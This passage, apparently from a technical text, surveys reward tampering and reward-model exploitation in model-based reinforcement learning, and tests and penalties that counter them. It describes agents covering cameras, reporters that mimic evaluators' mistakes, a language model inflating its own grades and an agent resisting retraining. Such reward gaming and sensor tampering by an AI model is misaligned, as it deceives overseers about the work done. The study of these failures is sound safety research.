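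The first worked example has three hidden switches. The agent can observe two of them, and it earns 1 whenever its action matches the third. It can also overwrite both observations, an ability known as a delusion box. The switches follow a fixed pattern, with a 1 per cent chance of deviating at each step. Hibbard proves that the agent does not overwrite its observations. Doing so would earn nothing directly, because the reward depends on the third switch itself, and the agent would gradually lose track of the pattern.

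The proof covers only this example. In a deterministic environment, an agent that had learned the pattern would no longer need its sensors, so it would have no reason to protect them. The designer must also describe the important part of the model before the agent has learned it, and the description may match nothing in the finished model.

Hibbard concedes in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the approach needs an accurate model, but argues that an inaccurate one would cause simpler disasters first, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. This is a fair reply for a model that is inaccurate everywhere, but it is less convincing for one that works well in ordinary use and has never been trained on observations from a covered lens.

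### Why tampering can stop paying

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses tampering with the reward function's input, defined as changing the relationship between the true state and that input beyond the range the designers intended. A robot tampers in this sense if it tapes a picture of a diamond to its camera lens. Turning its head also changes what the camera shows, but within the intended range.

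Everitt and colleagues draw a diagram of which quantities affect which, and look for routes from the agent's actions to its reward. If the reward depends on the image, one route runs from the action through the camera and the image to the reward, so tampering with the camera may increase the reward. They consider basing the reward on the agent's belief state instead, which can be a probability distribution over situations or the internal state of a recurrent network. The agent then uses its observations only to keep the belief accurate.

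The rules of probability show why this can work. Let a be an action that affects the camera but not the floor, and o the next observation. For an accurate belief,

$$\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,P(\text{clean} \mid o, a) = P(\text{clean} \mid a)$$

The left side is the average belief the agent expects to have after looking, and the right side is its belief beforehand. Covering the lens doesn't change the floor, so it can't raise this average. If the reward is proportional to the probability that the floor is clean, covering the lens doesn't increase the expected reward.

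A threshold in the reward removes this protection. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the floor is clean, and earns 1 if that probability is above 50 per cent when the task ends. If it covers the lens, its belief stays at 60 per cent and it earns 1 for certain. If it looks, it earns 1 only when the floor is clean, so its expected reward is 0.6. The robot does better by not looking, even though its belief is accurate. Hibbard's formula avoids this when each hidden state has its own fixed utility, because it averages those utilities, but an ordinary reward head can learn a threshold.

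### What the argument assumes

The belief has to contain the facts that matter, which is the sufficiency condition from earlier. Everitt and colleagues point out that, for a model trained to predict observations, representing progress on the task is useful only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress. If the robot's camera never shows the space under the sofa, the belief may not track litter there.

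The reward function also has to score the belief correctly. Otherwise the agent can seek out beliefs that the function scores too highly, which is ordinary reward hacking.

Finally, the agent must have no incentive to corrupt the belief itself. Retraining can change how a latent state encodes the world, so a fixed reward function might then reward a dirty floor. An agent that foresees this may try to prevent the retraining. An agent that plans as if its current model will stay in use has no incentive to influence later models, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. PlaNet and Dreamer appear to come close to planning this way, because their imagined futures use the current network weights and include no retraining.

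*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates direct self-delusion from shifting the evidence about which utility function is right. A reward on the believed state addresses the first. But if the reward model keeps learning from people's labels of the robot's real camera footage, the robot might still gain by making that footage misleading, so that the next reward model is easier to satisfy.

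When the agent and the reward function share a camera, covering it also blinds the agent, which deters tampering somewhat. Everitt and colleagues note that giving the reward function a separate camera removes this deterrent and strengthens the incentive to tamper.

### The two actions scored again

The cleaning robot's choice shows how much depends on these assumptions. The litter counts are the same as before, and only what the reward model scores has changed:

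| What the reward scores | Clean | Cover the lens | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litter in the image | −2 | 0 | Cover |
| Believed litter, accurate belief | −2 | −10 | Clean |
| Believed litter, dark frame mistaken for a clean floor | −2 | 0 | Cover |
| The latent state's record of the image | −2 | 0 | Cover |

In the third row, covering the lens can be the better choice even if the world model is only partly mistaken. If the model assigns probability q to a clean floor after the lens goes dark, covering scores −10(1 − q), which is higher than −2 when q exceeds 80 per cent.

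The fourth row is harder to prevent, because a latent state trained to reconstruct images must hold information about the picture as well as the room. Suppose the reward model predicts

$$\hat r = -\left[\,w \times \text{litter on the floor} + (1-w) \times \text{litter in the picture}\,\right]$$

Covering the lens scores −10w, so the robot cleans only if w is above 0.2. If the lens was clear in every training example and all the litter was in view, the two counts were always equal. Every value of w then fits the labels perfectly, so the training loss does not favour values above 0.2 over values below it.

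This also applies to rewards recorded by a machine. If a program computes the rewards from the camera image, a reward head that reads h and z learns to predict the program's score for that image.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) develops this objection with an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. A network predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, another model learns their judgements, and a search picks the sequence whose predicted video that model rates highest. That sequence may involve replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. To predict the video correctly, though, the network probably has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state.

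Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second head, the reporter, which reads the internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People provide the training answers for situations simple enough for them to judge. A reward head trained on human labels for latent states has essentially the same structure.

Christiano and colleagues describe two ways the reporter could learn to answer questions. A direct translator turns the network's own description of the room into an answer, while a human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers whenever the person is right, so they have the same training loss if every label is correct. If the diamond has gone but the system has tampered with the camera too skilfully for a person to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond has gone and the human simulator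 reports that it is safe. When some labels are wrong, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces the mistakes.

Reward models fitted to imagined clips are vulnerable to sensor tampering. The labellers in the DROPJ experiments saw only decoded video. If an imagined robot stuck a photograph of a clean floor over its lens, an accurate decoder would show a clean floor and the labeller would approve.

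### Proposed remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test each remedy by looking for a possible case, even an unlikely one, in which it would fail.

The most practical remedy is to improve the labels by having a person tamper with the camera on purpose and then label the result, knowing what really happened. For the cleaning robot, an engineer could cover the lens over ten pieces of litter and record a reward of −10, which would force w to 1 in the formula above. This remedy would fail if the reporter simulated a more careful person who checks for every trick people can think of. Such a reporter would get all these labels right but still miss a trick that depends on physics nobody understands.

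AI assistants could help people understand more, but training may give the predictor knowledge that would take far more computation to explain to a person. People could instead adopt the predictor's model of the world, but that model may contain nothing they recognise as a diamond.

The other remedies add a penalty to the reporter's training loss:

| Penalty on | Why it might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
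|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It needn't contain a whole model of human reasoning | Translation may be more complex still if the predictor is huge |
| Computation | It can reuse the predictor's work | Simulating a person may be cheap enough on the training questions |
| Reading late results | The state of the room comes before the final video | What a person will believe may be settled before what happens |
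| Working with many predictors | Translation depends on one predictor's details | A simulator can recognise its own predictor and give nonsense for any other |
| Inconsistent answers | A simulator's answers may conflict across similar situations | A simulator can learn to pass the checks |

In the third counterexample, a robber first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever, and will take the diamond later only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, a person is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the robber may or may not take it. A reporter trained to answer from early results can save computation by answering "safe" at that point.

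Christiano and colleagues consider the counterexamples to the computation and consistency penalties much less conclusive than the others. For a household robot, staged tampering may also be enough, because engineers can probably think of most of what the robot could do to its camera. The counterexamples matter more as agents find ways to tamper that people can't anticipate.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally proved part of the argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn the pattern of those mistakes, every agent that performs optimally under all changes of conditions simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator is perfect during training but would make mistakes outside it, a training method that does not favor any one of several equally capable agents may still produce one that simulates the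 evaluator.

The second theorem shows that a risk exists, but not how large it is. Real training tends to favour some solutions over others, though nobody has shown that it favours the direct translator. The impossibility result is also limited to methods that judge an agent by its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest getting feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings.

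### What experiments have tested

A direct test would fit one reward model to camera images and another to a world model's latent states, then train an agent on each in an environment where it could cover the camera lens. Everitt and colleagues left empirical tests of their designs to future work, and each experiment below tests only part of the question.

Ordinary reinforcement learning agents learn to tamper with sensors when doing so increases their reward. In a small grid world from *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), an agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera is meant to end the episode after the first box, but the agent can block its view and push in a second. According to the released data in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), the ordinary agent ended up doing this 91.5 per cent of the time. *MONA* found that tampering became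 more likely as the agent optimised over a longer horizon, and that a one-step horizon prevented it. A belief-based reward wouldn't automatically help here, because both boxes really are in the hole. It would have to give no reward for boxes after the first.

A short horizon can't prevent tampering that is rewarded immediately. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that if tampering always yields a reward of 1 and honest actions yield at most r, tampering is better by at least 1 − r whatever the discount factor. They also trained a language model to write summaries and grade them. When its own grade was the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy was about 0.05. With an external reward, accuracy was about 0.20. When the model graded itself but its grades didn't affect the reward, they were still inflated, exceeding its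 accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when they were the reward.

The closest test of a reward read from internal states also used a language model. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers, on the internal activations of Gemma 3 to predict whether the model had properly corrected a false claim. The probes' scores were the main part of the reward. The full system made false claims 58 per cent less often, but only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. The rest came from detecting and correcting claims, with the system choosing the best of 32 attempts.

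Two features of that experiment would suit a world model. The labels came from a larger model that could search the web, so they depended less on what merely looked true. The probes also read a frozen copy of the original model during training. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) trains a model to write tasks and also takes its reward from a frozen model, so the policy can't raise the reward by shifting the activations that the probe reads. Dreamer 4's frozen transformer should give similar protection during imagination training. Neither language-model experiment gave the agent a sensor to tamper with.

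There is some evidence that a network's internal state can represent the correct answer when its output is wrong. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes, especially on the middle layers, usually recovered the correct answer anyway. This supports the hope that a reward model can find the right part of a latent state, but the errors in this study were trained in deliberately and triggered by a simple keyword.

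Results on tampering itself are weaker. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) reports that no detection technique beat the simplest baselines on its datasets about code correctness. The datasets were also fixed, so nothing was searching for tampering that the detectors would miss. A planner would do this if its reward depended on the detectors.

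## Limiting exploitation and testing before deployment

An engineer can reduce the gain from exploiting errors in the learned models, and then test for the errors that remain. The safeguards adjust the score of each imagined step, where an imagined run starts, how long it lasts, and how much the finished run counts in training.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train a policy entirely on recorded data and lower the predicted reward wherever the model is likely to be wrong:

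$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here u estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets how heavily uncertainty is penalized. A common choice for u is the disagreement between the predictions of an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task.

Suppose four world models, each with its own reward head, predict the total reward of two plans for taking a bend. The numbers are made up. To keep the arithmetic short, this example applies the penalty to the whole plan, whereas MOPO applies it at every step.

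| Plan | Four predictions | Mean | Standard deviation | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake, then steer | 9, 10, 10, 11 | 10 | 0.7 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| Cut across the grass | 6, 10, 14, 18 | 12 | 4.5 | 11.1 | 7.5 |

Without a penalty, the car cuts across the grass. With a penalty of λ = 1, it brakes. The car's choice changes at about λ = 0.53, so at λ = 0.2 it still cuts across the grass.

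Yu and colleagues prove that a policy's penalised return never exceeds its true return if u is at least as large as the model's real error everywhere and λ is large enough. If no reward exceeds 1 in size, λ = γ/(1 − γ) is enough. With γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so a model error of 0.01 would lead to a penalty of at least 0.99, almost as large as the largest possible reward. Nobody knows how to compute such a u for a neural network, so in practice people estimate u with a rule of thumb and tune λ. The proof also assumes that the reward function is known. For a learned reward, Yu and colleagues suggest treating the reward as part of the next state, so u must cover the reward model's errors too.

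The penalty in MOPO's main version is the largest standard deviation that any member of the ensemble predicts for its own output. It rises where the outcome is random as well as where the models lack data, so it penalises a gamble even if the model predicts the odds correctly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty in MOPO-style methods as typically ensemble disagreement, which measures what the models don't know for lack of data.

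The penalty made a large difference when the task changed. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated ant running straight ahead and used them to train a policy with a reward for running at an angle of 30 degrees. The policy scored 2,531 with the main penalty, 2,256 with a penalty based on ensemble disagreement and 19 with no penalty. The best recorded run scored 2,312 under the new reward, so the policy with the main penalty did better than any run in its data. The method failed at 60 and 90 degrees, where the recordings contained nothing close enough to learn from.

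Caution can also reduce performance. On recordings of a one-legged hopper that mixed expert and mediocre runs, MOPO scored 23.7 on a scale where an expert scores 100. The unpenalised method it builds on scored 56.0, and behaviour cloning scored 111.9. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that ensemble penalties tracked the real model error best, but that the best λ and run length differed greatly from MOPO's. Much longer imagined runs and a stronger penalty improved performance on some hopper and walker tasks. Finding these settings usually takes real trials, which is a problem if the penalty was meant to avoid real failures.

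### The penalty on latent states

An ensemble of video models would be expensive. Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models*, therefore built LOMPO, which has one encoder and several dynamics models that all predict its latent states. At each training step, LOMPO picks one dynamics model at random to make the prediction. This keeps all of them in the same latent space and costs about as much as training one. The penalised reward is

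$$\tilde r_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \hat r(s_t^{(i)}, a_t) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i\left[\log \mathcal{T}_i(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\right]$$

Each of the K dynamics models predicts a next state, and a single reward model scores all the predictions. LOMPO then samples one of these states to continue the run. The penalty is large if the dynamics models assign that state very different log-probabilities.

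One test of LOMPO used a real robot arm that had to close a drawer. The data were 1,000 recordings from an earlier project, and the reward came from a classifier trained on 200 images labelled open or closed. LOMPO closed the drawer in 19 of 25 trials, while the same kind of agent without the penalty never closed it.

In five of the six failures, the arm hooked the handle and pushed but left the drawer slightly open. Rafailov and colleagues suspect that the classifier labeled a slightly open drawer as closed. LOMPO's penalty can't detect this error, because the dynamics models may all predict the slightly open drawer correctly. Detecting it would require several reward models as well, like the four classifiers in ReQueST. Reward heads are small and can share one frozen latent state, so adding a few takes little extra computation.

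### When the whole ensemble is wrong

Adding reward models helps only if they disagree. Suppose no recording contains pale grass, so all four reward models mistake it for tarmac and predict 12 for the shortcut. The disagreement is then zero, and no value of λ will stop the car from taking the shortcut.

Networks trained on the same recordings and labels tend to share errors. If each network's error has a standard deviation of σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, then for K networks

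$$\text{error of the average} = \sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}} \qquad \text{disagreement} = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

With five networks and ρ = 0.8, the average is typically wrong by 0.92σ, but the networks differ by only 0.45σ, so their disagreement understates the real error by about half. A planner makes this worse because it searches for plans with high predicted reward and little disagreement, which favors plans whose reward all the networks overestimate.

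Using different training recordings, labellers or network designs can lower ρ. A penalty for departing from recorded behaviour, like the one in Dreamer 4, doesn't rely on disagreement, but it discourages good new behaviour as well as bad.

### Short runs from real situations

Imagined runs also become less reliable as they get longer. If each short stretch of prediction had a 2 per cent chance of a serious error, a run of 60 stretches would be free of serious errors 30 per cent of the time, and a run of 15 would be free of them 74 per cent of the time. Starting from a recorded situation close to the decisive moment shortens the run and avoids much of this risk.

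*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its world model generates video, and a small classifier judges from the generated frames whether the robot has succeeded. Some imagined runs start at the beginning of the task, and others near the point where the policy tends to fail. After this imagined practice, Jiang and colleagues record the improved policy in the real environment and retrain the world model on the recordings.

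Average success rose from 40.5 to 69.5 per cent on the LIBERO robot tasks, with policies that started from one demonstration per task. Reinforcement learning directly in the LIBERO simulator, with the same budget of 2,500 runs for each group of ten tasks, reached 44.6 per cent. On real robots, success rose from 51.1 to 80.0 per cent with one arm and from 15.5 to 28.9 per cent with a less precise one.

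Tests on two of the four LIBERO groups separate the effects of the two safeguards:

| Recordings used for the world model | Late starts? | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 50.0% |
| 1,500 of the starting policy | Yes | 75.8% |
| 2,500 of the starting policy | Yes | 77.5% |
| 1,500 of the starting policy, 1,000 of the improved one | No | 79.7% |
| 1,500 of the starting policy, 1,000 of the improved one | Yes | 82.5% |

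For the same number of recordings, collecting the last 1,000 with the improved policy added 5 points, and late starts added 2.8. Most of the gain came without the refresh, so both safeguards are useful additions to a world model that already worked fairly well. The training curves show that success in the world model could keep rising while real success lagged behind, and that the refresh brought the two closer together.

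*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) extended the method to several camera views and longer tasks. Average success across six real-robot tasks rose from 39.2 to 55.8 per cent, with 20 trials per task. The longest task, packing a phone into a box, has four stages and takes about 700 steps. Imagined runs that started from the beginning of the task increasingly overestimated how often the robot completed the later stages. Imagined runs that started from recorded frames at the beginning of each stage came closer to the real rates.

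Practising each stage equally often from such starts raised success at the whole phone task from 30 to 75 per cent. But when Zhou and colleagues used the same starts in proportion to how often full runs reached each stage, success fell to 20 per cent, because the policy got too little practice at closing the lid. Full-length runs with a reward for each stage reached 55 per cent, which is 11 successes in 20 trials, compared with 15 in 20 for the best method.

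The method takes extra human work, since people have to mark where each stage begins and label successes for four reward models. It also can't start from situations that nobody has recorded. Short runs don't make the safe horizon easier to meet, either.

As the policy changes, it also reaches states that nobody has labelled. Retraining the world model on these states improves its predictions but adds no reward labels, so the engineer should send some of each new batch of recordings to labellers.

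### Counting doubtful runs for less

Some imagined runs will still be wrong. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, a method from September 2026, train a detector that gives every eight-frame clip of generated video a score H, from 0 for reliable to 1 for unreliable. The detector learns from clips for which a real recording of the same actions exists, with targets based on differences in content, depth and motion, plus a measure of image quality. During imagined practice it needs no recording, and the reward becomes

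$$\hat R = (1 - \alpha H)\,R$$

With α = 0.3 and H = 0.5, an imagined success is worth 0.85 instead of 1. The policy can still learn from it, but it learns less than it would from a success that looks reliable.

Chen and colleagues tested the detector on 50 clips, 18 of which people had marked as hallucinated. It ranked a hallucinated clip as less reliable than a non-hallucinated one 94 per cent of the time. Ranking by image quality alone was right 31 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing, so a sharp picture is no evidence that the prediction is right.

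On three groups of LIBERO tasks, average success rose from 48.7 to 63.7 per cent, compared with 60.9 per cent for the same training without the detector. The detector raised success by 8 points on one group and 2.6 on another but lowered it by 2.4 on the third. On that third group, α = 1 would have worked better than the 0.3 used for the reported figure. On two tasks with a real G1 robot, the method succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, against 27 for the starting policy and 29 for WoVR, a difference too small to be strong evidence that the method is better.

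Multiplying the reward also fails when rewards can be negative. A crash that the detector rates as unreliable would lose the agent 85 points instead of 100, so the agent would score higher with such a crash than with one rated reliable. MOPO's subtraction doesn't have this problem.

*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, May 2026) uses a simpler filter that discards doubtful successes. The world model is trained on other tasks, and a general vision-language model serves as the judge. Whenever the judge labels a video a success, the world model generates the video again from the same actions with new random noise. If the judge labels the second video a failure, the attempt no longer affects the policy.

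Imagined practice raised the policies' average success rate from 43.4 per cent to 49.4 per cent without the filter and to 52.3 per cent with it. Generating the imagined runs took about 1.3 times as long with the filter. The gain was largest on long tasks, where random errors have the most time to build up.

The filter catches occasional errors better than consistent ones. If the world model shows a false success for 30 per cent of noise samples, that success passes the second check 30 per cent of the time. If it shows one for 95 per cent of samples, the check catches it only 5 per cent of the time. An inaccurate success classifier causes similar problems. When Wang and colleagues replaced the vision-language model with a classifier trained on ten demonstrations and left out the filter, imagined practice lowered average success from 43.4 to 31.7 per cent. The classifier was trained only on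 expert recordings and misjudged the imperfect attempts that the world model generated.

### What carries over to latent rewards

WoVR, WoVR+, HaWMPO and the filter by Wang and colleagues all generate video and judge success from it, so their results only partly apply to rewards on latent states. Late starts and fresh recordings reduce errors in the dynamics, which latent world models also have. But a latent reward model, unlike a model that judges success from video, needs refitting every time the world model is refreshed.

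HaWMPO's detector would need new targets, such as the distance between an imagined latent state and the one that the encoder infers from the real frame. The filter is easier to adapt. The world model can repeat the same actions with new samples of z, and the engineer can discard runs whose predicted return changes a lot. This would be quick because it needs no images, but none of the four papers tests it.

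### Inspecting the highest-scoring states

The first test should use the agent's imagined runs, because held-out recordings contain few of the states that a planner would steer towards. The engineer takes the highest-scoring state from each of 100 runs, decodes it along with the few seconds before it, and asks people who can't see the scores to judge it. Taking only one state per run avoids filling the sample with near-copies of the same moment. ReQueST's reward-maximising queries can find more states to judge.

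Another 100 states, chosen at random from the same runs, provide a baseline. If 2 of the random states are false positives and 20 of the top-scoring ones are, the agent is exploiting the reward model. Unintelligible states need a separate count, because a high score for one is itself a fault. Even if none of the 100 states is a false positive, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent.

This test catches mistakes that a person can see, such as pale grass scored as tarmac. It misses facts that only h contains, sensor tampering that also fools the viewer, and states whose high score is correct but which the real car would never reach.

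### Accuracy by depth and agreement with real returns

To find errors of that last kind, the engineer can replay the actions from held-out recordings in the world model and compare predicted with recorded rewards 1, 5 and 15 steps ahead. Crashes and successes again need separate error figures. Smolyanskiy and Shock found LunarLander's shrinking crash penalty this way. If the error is small at 1 step and large at 15, the engineer can shorten the horizon or improve the dynamics.

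When outcomes depend on chance, a single imagined run may differ from the recording without being wrong, so the comparison should use averages over many runs. The test also covers only the recorded actions, and the model's predictions may go wrong much sooner when a planner tries actions unlike those in the recordings.

To include those actions, the engineer can run several policies both in the world model and in reality and check whether the two rank them in the same order. The set should include policies that have trained hard against the learned reward, since weak ones rarely exploit it. The real score must come from the designers' own judgement, because the learned reward would repeat its mistakes. Spearman's rank correlation summarises the agreement:

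$$1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between a policy's two ranks and n is the number of policies. Identical rankings score 1 and opposite rankings score −1.

Zhou and colleagues made this comparison for WoVR+ with two policies on each of three real tasks, using 120 real and 120 imagined runs per pair. The rank correlation across the six points was 0.94, so only one neighbouring pair was in the wrong order. That is good agreement, but part of it may arise because some tasks are harder than others. Choosing between two policies for the same task requires a comparison within that task.

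Rank agreement reflects the combined effect of errors in the reward model and the dynamics, but doesn't show where they are. It can also miss a rare disaster if no policy in the set causes one. Running the real trials takes the most effort. With 20 trials, a measured success rate of 75 per cent has a margin of error of about 19 points, so policies that differ by 10 points can easily be ranked in the wrong order.

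### Changing the appearance

A reward model may rely on a colour or background that happened to match the labels. The engineer can test this by recolouring the scene, changing the light or moving the camera slightly while keeping the events the same. The predicted rewards should hardly change. The engineer should also check that the reward falls when the car looks the same but has two wheels on the grass.

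DROPJ's trouble with recoloured road and grass showed that changes need testing together as well as one at a time. This kind of test catches only the shortcuts that the engineer has thought of. A failure may also come from the encoder, which engineers can check by testing whether a new classifier can still tell road from grass using the latent states of the recoloured scenes.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

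In a simulator, the engineer may have a trusted reward to compare with the learned one, but comparing them step by step can be misleading. Suppose one reward gives 10 points for finishing a lap, while the other gives 1 point for each tenth of the lap and takes it back if the car reverses. With no discounting (γ = 1), both give 10 points for a finished lap, but they differ on most steps. The difference is an example of potential shaping, which adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for some function φ of the state and doesn't change which policy is best.

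EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), removes such differences first. It replaces each reward R with

$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\right]$$

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently from fixed distributions. Any shaping term cancels out. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two transformed rewards over many transitions, and the distance is

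$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, and a correlation of 0.92 gives 0.2. Multiplying one reward by a positive number doesn't change the distance.

The independent draws include impossible transitions, such as a car that is at the first bend and one step later at the finish. A learned reward model has never trained on such transitions, so its outputs for them are arbitrary, but these outputs still affect the distance.

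Wulfe, Balakrishna and colleagues addressed this with DARD, the dynamics-aware reward distance, in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022). DARD draws S′ from a model of what follows s, and S″ from a model of what follows s′:

$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\right]$$

DARD still cancels out reward shaping, and the transitions it uses stay closer to ones that could really happen. In simulated tests, it was better than earlier distances at predicting how well a policy trained on a learned reward would perform.

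A world model can supply the transitions for comparing the learned reward with the trusted one, but its errors then affect the comparison. The trusted reward also has to score the same situations, and a simulator's reward rule doesn't work on imagined latent states. Taking the transitions from the simulator and encoding their images into latent states solves both problems, but only for robots that have a simulator.

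Both distances detect a generally inaccurate reward model without any policy training. They can miss an error in a few rare states because it barely affects a correlation over thousands of transitions, even though a planner may go straight to those states.

### From test results to a decision

The engineer should set the pass marks before seeing the results. The table shows made-up results for three racing cars, each with its own world model and reward model.

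| Test | Pass mark | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives in 100 top-scoring states | At most 3 | 1 | 22 | 2 |
| Average reward error, 1 step ahead | At most 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Average reward error, 15 steps ahead | At most 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Rank correlation over eight policies | At least 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Change in reward with recoloured grass | At most 5% | 3% | 40% | 4% |
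| DARD distance from the simulator's reward | At most 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Decision | | Deploy with limits | Relabel | Retrain the world model |

Car B's predictions are still accurate 15 steps ahead, but its reward model gives high scores to states that people reject, and recolouring the grass changes those scores. The fault is therefore probably in the reward model. DARD didn't detect the fault because pale grass is rare in the simulator's transitions. Before collecting new labels, the engineer should check that a simple classifier can tell pale grass from tarmac using the latent state. If it can't, the encoder needs retraining first.

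Car C's top-scoring states look right and its one-step rewards are accurate, but the error grows twelvefold by step 15. The engineer should record new runs of the current policy, retrain the world model on them and refit the reward model. A shorter horizon may help in the meantime.

Car A passes every test. Its single false positive in 100 states is compatible with a true rate of about 5 per cent, so the first real laps should be slow, with a person ready to stop the car. Cars B and C need every test repeated on newly imagined states after their repairs, because a retrained agent can exploit different errors.
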